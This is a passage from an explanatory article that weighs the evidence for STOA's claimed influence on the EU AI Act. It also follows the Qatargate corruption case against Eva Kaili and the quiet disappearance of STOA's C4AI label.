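STOA's claims about its influence grew over time. Its 2021 annual report credits its work on AI with "a substantial contribution to policy debates", a phrase it also uses about the Green Deal. In June 2024, the European Science-Media Hub wrote that STOA had been "feeding the discussions" on the Act. That October, *Linking tech, science & policy* (Filote and Furman, 2024), a post on the EPRS blog, said that the Panel had "played a crucial role" in shaping EU regulation of AI, particularly the AI Act, but named no article, amendment or study to support this.

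The comparisons above show only that the advice and the law often agree. Some agreement was likely anyway, because the board members alone raised more than a dozen points and the studies added many more options. Evidence that legislators used the advice could be, for example, a citation in the Commission's impact assessment, a Parliament resolution or a committee's opinion on the Act, or an MEP crediting a study with an amendment. Even a citation would not prove that the law would have been different without STOA, since politicians also cite research to support decisions they have already made.

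The annual report lists the "relevant European Parliament files" for each project, often including the AI Act, but this does not show that anyone working on the Act used the studies. The Act is listed under the study on automation and work, which STOA published in January 2021, and under the study on the liability of online platforms, from February. The Commission proposed the Act only in April, so STOA must have added these labels later, to show that the subjects were related.

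STOA's deepfakes, biometrics and public-private studies came out after the Commission proposed the AI Act. They could only have affected the later negotiations, in which the Parliament and the member states' governments changed the Commission's draft.

STOA had some access to those negotiations, but not through the Parliament's two rapporteurs for the Act, Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, and Dragoș Tudorache, who had chaired AIDA. Neither was on the STOA Panel at the end of 2021. Four Panel members did sit on the two committees that led the work: Geese, Maria Manuel Leitão Marques and Karen Melchior on the internal market committee, and Marina Kaljurand on the civil liberties committee. Voss, who had spoken at the OECD event, and Deirdre Clune, who appeared in the second podcast, later negotiated on the Act for the centre-right European People's Party. STOA could have had influence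 through these contacts, but they don't show whether Voss or Clune took anything from STOA, and both had many other advisers.

Others called for the same changes, sometimes earlier and with more authority. In a joint opinion adopted on 18 June 2021, six days before the INAB meeting and before either STOA study on these subjects came out, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor called for bans on all social scoring, on most emotion recognition and on using biometrics to sort people by sensitive traits. AIDA also warned in its final report about profiling citizens to rank them (Pingen, 2022, *AIDA Adopts Report on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age*). The idea of regulating AI according to risk had wide support too. The member states' governments asked for it in 2020, and the Commission held a public consultation that year, according to a European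 Parliament (2024) briefing.

Some of the best matches have a more obvious explanation. The law firm Pillsbury attributes the late addition of general-purpose models to the launch of systems based on large language models. ChatGPT was in the news every day during the final negotiations, so legislators could see the gap without the record of a 2021 meeting. The new definition of AI closely follows one that the OECD adopted in 2023. STOA was the OECD's partner, but the Commission and many EU governments dealt with the OECD directly.

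The change to the definition of biometric data is probably the best candidate for real influence, because it is a small drafting point and the biometrics study dealt with that part of the text. But any lawyer comparing the draft's definitions could have found the same gap. On this evidence, the claim of June 2024 is reasonable, since STOA clearly gave MEPs relevant and often good advice while they were discussing the Act. Justifying the word "crucial" would require at least one provision that can be traced to STOA, and Filote and Furman don't offer one.

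## Leadership, Qatargate and what became of C4AI

The October 2024 post that called STOA's role in the AI Act "crucial" reviewed five years of STOA's work on AI without mentioning C4AI. Belgian police had arrested Eva Kaili, the politician most closely associated with the centre, in December 2022 in the corruption investigation known as Qatargate, and she did not stand in the 2024 elections. There is little evidence that the scandal ended C4AI.

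### Who led STOA and C4AI

Kaili chaired the STOA Panel when it created C4AI, and led the centre in that role until January 2022. In December 2021, STOA gave its patronage to the Athens Roundtable, an international conference on AI and the rule of law. The Parliament then elected her one of its 14 Vice-Presidents, and she became the one responsible for STOA. This kept her on the Panel, and she also chaired INAB, STOA's board of outside experts.

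Christian Ehler, a German Christian Democrat, succeeded her as chair. Filote and Furman report that the Panel re-elected him on 24 October 2024 for the first half of the new parliamentary term. Lina Gálvez, a Spanish Social Democrat, became first vice-chair and Ivars Ijabs second vice-chair. Victor Negrescu, a Romanian Social Democrat, became the Vice-President responsible for STOA. Ehler and Ijabs had both been vice-chairs when the Panel created C4AI, so they were not new to the project.

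### The case against Kaili

On 9 December 2022, police raided addresses across Brussels and arrested Kaili at her home. Brezar (2025), in *Three years on, former MEP Kaili still awaits trial*, reports that they found €150,000 in cash there and €600,000 at the home of Antonio Panzeri, a former Italian MEP whom the authorities consider the mastermind. Police had already stopped her father at a Brussels hotel with a suitcase containing several hundred thousand euros. On 13 December the Parliament removed Kaili as Vice-President by 625 votes to one, with two abstentions. She spent four months in pre-trial detention, then remained under house arrest until May 2023.

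Prosecutors allege that Qatar, Morocco and Mauritania paid MEPs and their staff to influence the Parliament's decisions. According to the authorities, the aims included stopping resolutions that condemned Qatar's human rights record and making it easier for Qatari citizens to get EU visas. Qatar and Morocco deny this. Kaili faces charges of corruption, money laundering and participation in a criminal organisation, and has consistently denied them. Her partner Francesco Giorgi, a parliamentary assistant who had worked for Panzeri, admitted taking bribes but said she was not directly involved, according to Brezar.

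None of these charges concerns STOA, C4AI or AI policy.

No court has convicted Kaili, and as of December 2026 she has not stood trial. In Belgium an investigating judge can charge suspects while still collecting evidence, and other judges decide later whether to send them to trial. This is how she could face charges for years even though there had been no indictments three years after the raids, according to Brussels Signal's *Italian court to dismiss its final part of Qatargate investigation* (2025).

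Much of the delay comes from disputes about how the investigators worked. Michel Claise, the investigating judge who ordered Kaili's arrest, had to withdraw in June 2023 because his son was in business with the son of Marie Arena, a Belgian MEP who later became a suspect herself. Defence lawyers also attack the credibility of Panzeri, who agreed in January 2023 to cooperate in exchange for a lighter sentence. Giorgi secretly recorded an investigator saying that Panzeri was lying. Prosecutors want the recording excluded because they consider the circumstances of the recording unclear.

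Kaili's main legal argument is that investigators breached her parliamentary immunity, which protects MEPs from arrest unless the police catch them committing an offence. Claise used Kaili's father's arrest with the suitcase to justify searching her home at once. Her lawyers say that investigators engineered this situation to get around her immunity, and that they had already been breaching it since they opened the investigation in July 2022. The Parliament is a civil party in the case, meaning it claims to be a victim of the alleged crimes, and its lawyers asked the judges to reject her argument, according to Belga's *Qatargate*.

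The Brussels Court of Appeal heard the parties in December 2025 and mostly ruled against the defence. LaPresse's *Qatargate court of appeal rules immunity remains intact investigation may continue* (2026), citing the Belgian newspaper Le Soir, reports that the court found the security services' early inquiries had not directly targeted Kaili or two other former MEPs. The court added that they were suspects because of alleged crimes, not because of their opinions, which immunity also protects. The ruling let the investigation continue but did not decide anyone's guilt, and the defence can still raise some of its objections if there is a trial.

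The investigators then turned to Dimitris Avramopoulos, a Greek former member of the European Commission. Belgium issued a warrant for his arrest, reported in June in Euronews' *Belgium issues arrest warrant for ex-commissioner Avramopoulos* (2026), but cancelled it after he agreed to testify voluntarily. He had sat on the board of Panzeri's NGO, and police questioned him for two days in September about his links to Panzeri. He says his messages to Giorgi concerned only the NGO, and that as commissioner he had opposed Qatar's visa request. Euractiv's *Qatargate : la police belge interroge un ancien commissaire grec*, published that month, still described Kaili as a main suspect.

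### The decisions in Milan and Luxembourg

Kaili has presented a recent Italian decision as a vindication. At a conference in October 2026, she said that an independent court in Milan had examined "the same evidence" and closed the case, and that the case increasingly looked like a judicial scandal rather than a political one (Newpost's *Εύα Καϊλή* (2026)). She added that Claise had left the case and that the head of Belgium's anti-corruption police had been replaced and was facing charges.

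The Milan inquiry, much narrower than the Belgian one, concerned suspected money laundering through Equality, a consultancy near Milan that closed in 2021. Brussels Signal puts the suspicious transfers at about €275,000, from England and Turkey, while Zazoom's *Qatargate e riciclaggio archiviata l' inchiesta su Equality a Milano* (2026) gives €320,000 from a single source. Panzeri and Giorgi maintained that the payments were legitimate, and the Turkish authorities did not answer the investigators' questions. The inquiry's closure helps the people suspected over Equality's income, but it does not explain the cash police found in Brussels or end the Belgian case.

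Three months earlier, Milan prosecutors had shelved a complaint by Kaili and Giorgi against Panzeri, according to Zazoom's *Qatargate la procura di Milano archivia la querela di Kaili e Giorgi* (2026). The prosecutors reasoned that Italian courts cannot judge what another EU country's justice system has done.

Kaili won a case at the EU's General Court in Luxembourg in July 2025. The court ruled that the Parliament had wrongly refused her access to documents related to a separate inquiry into allowances for parliamentary assistants (Riehle, 2025, *Former MEP Eva Kaili Gets Win before General Court*). The judgment did not settle whether she had misused any allowances.

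Nothing in the case so far gives readers grounds to distrust C4AI's studies. Kaili could influence which subjects STOA chose, and she was a lead member on the deepfakes project, but outside researchers wrote that study and published their reasoning in full. The favours prosecutors describe concerned Qatar's reputation and visas. A conviction would damage her standing as the centre's public face but would not make the researchers' analysis of the draft AI Act less sound.

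### How the name disappeared

STOA kept using the C4AI name for most of 2022. The name headed the list of AI publications that STOA issued that February. On 7 July, the Panel, by then under Ehler, approved the 2021 annual report, which included a chapter on C4AI, and the European Parliamentary Research Service published it that month. On 19 October, Lekaviciute still described C4AI as a body that "produces studies" and organises public events.

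Two years later, Filote and Furman did not mention C4AI when they listed STOA's main achievements of the 2019–2024 term, although STOA had launched it during that term. They named the European Science-Media Hub and a newer initiative, the European Parliament Forum for Academic Freedom. They put AI first among STOA's subjects, but credited this work to the Panel.

STOA's current page on the subject, "AI-related activities", doesn't use the name either. It refers to the AI Act's entry into force, so it was written or revised after August 2024. It gives AIDA, the former special committee, as its example of the Parliament's efforts on AI, and doesn't mention INAB.

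It is unclear whether STOA ever formally closed C4AI. It may not have needed to, because C4AI had so little organisation of its own that STOA could end it by no longer using the name. INAB, by contrast, had appointed members, so ending it would have meant either making a decision or letting their appointments lapse. It is unclear which, if either, happened.

### Possible reasons

The scandal is the most obvious explanation, though this is a guess about motives based on timing. Kaili had announced the centre, spoken for it and chaired its advisory board, and Lekaviciute's post came only seven weeks before the arrests, so officials might well have preferred a page that didn't remind people of her. But the two dated posts are two years apart, and several other things could have changed in that time. STOA also kept C4AI's statement of aims, which shows that it still wanted to do the work but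 does little to explain why it dropped the name.

Another possibility is that Ehler had different priorities. STOA launched the academic freedom forum in 2022, the year he took over, and on his re-election he called STOA "the best place for a depoliticised debate" on academic freedom. *유럽의회 STOA(미래과학기술) 패널 2022 연례보고서 발간(5.26)*, a summary of STOA's 2022 annual report by the Korean research centre K-ERC, lists nine events that year, on subjects from quantum technology to animal research, and only one has AI in its title. But the forum and C4AI coexisted for at least part of 2022, and STOA did not have to drop an AI label to work on academic freedom.

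The AI Act may have made the C4AI label less useful, because one of C4AI's aims was to help with legislation and most of that work was over once the Act entered into force. The revised page fits this explanation, since it looks ahead to implementing the Act. However, the EU amended the Act in 2026, which gave MEPs AI legislation to consider again and makes the explanation less convincing for the later period.

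A new parliamentary term also began in July 2024, and whoever updated the AI page may simply have dropped an old heading that no longer matched anything in STOA's organisation. More than one of these explanations could be true, and the dates aren't enough to choose between them. Neither the 2024 post nor the current page gives a reason.

### STOA's work on AI since 2023

STOA kept working on AI without using the C4AI name. In 2024 the technology assessment network EPTA published a report on AI and democracy, which STOA presents as an example of its cooperation with the network. In April 2025, STOA held a workshop on generative AI in science, a narrower subject than the general introductions of 2020 and closer to its chair's interest in research and academic life.

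The purpose of the advice has also changed. In 2021, STOA's experts could suggest a better definition or an extra ban while the AI Act was still a draft. The current page highlights the AI Pact, a voluntary scheme in which the Commission asks AI developers to meet the Act's main obligations before they have to. Advice now has to address whether companies and authorities can carry out the rules, and STOA's usual methods are less suited to that than to finding gaps in a draft.

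The Panel also has to divide its attention between AI and other subjects. In June 2025, for example, STOA and a group of six large research organisations held a summit on how research and innovation contribute to Europe's competitiveness and sovereignty.
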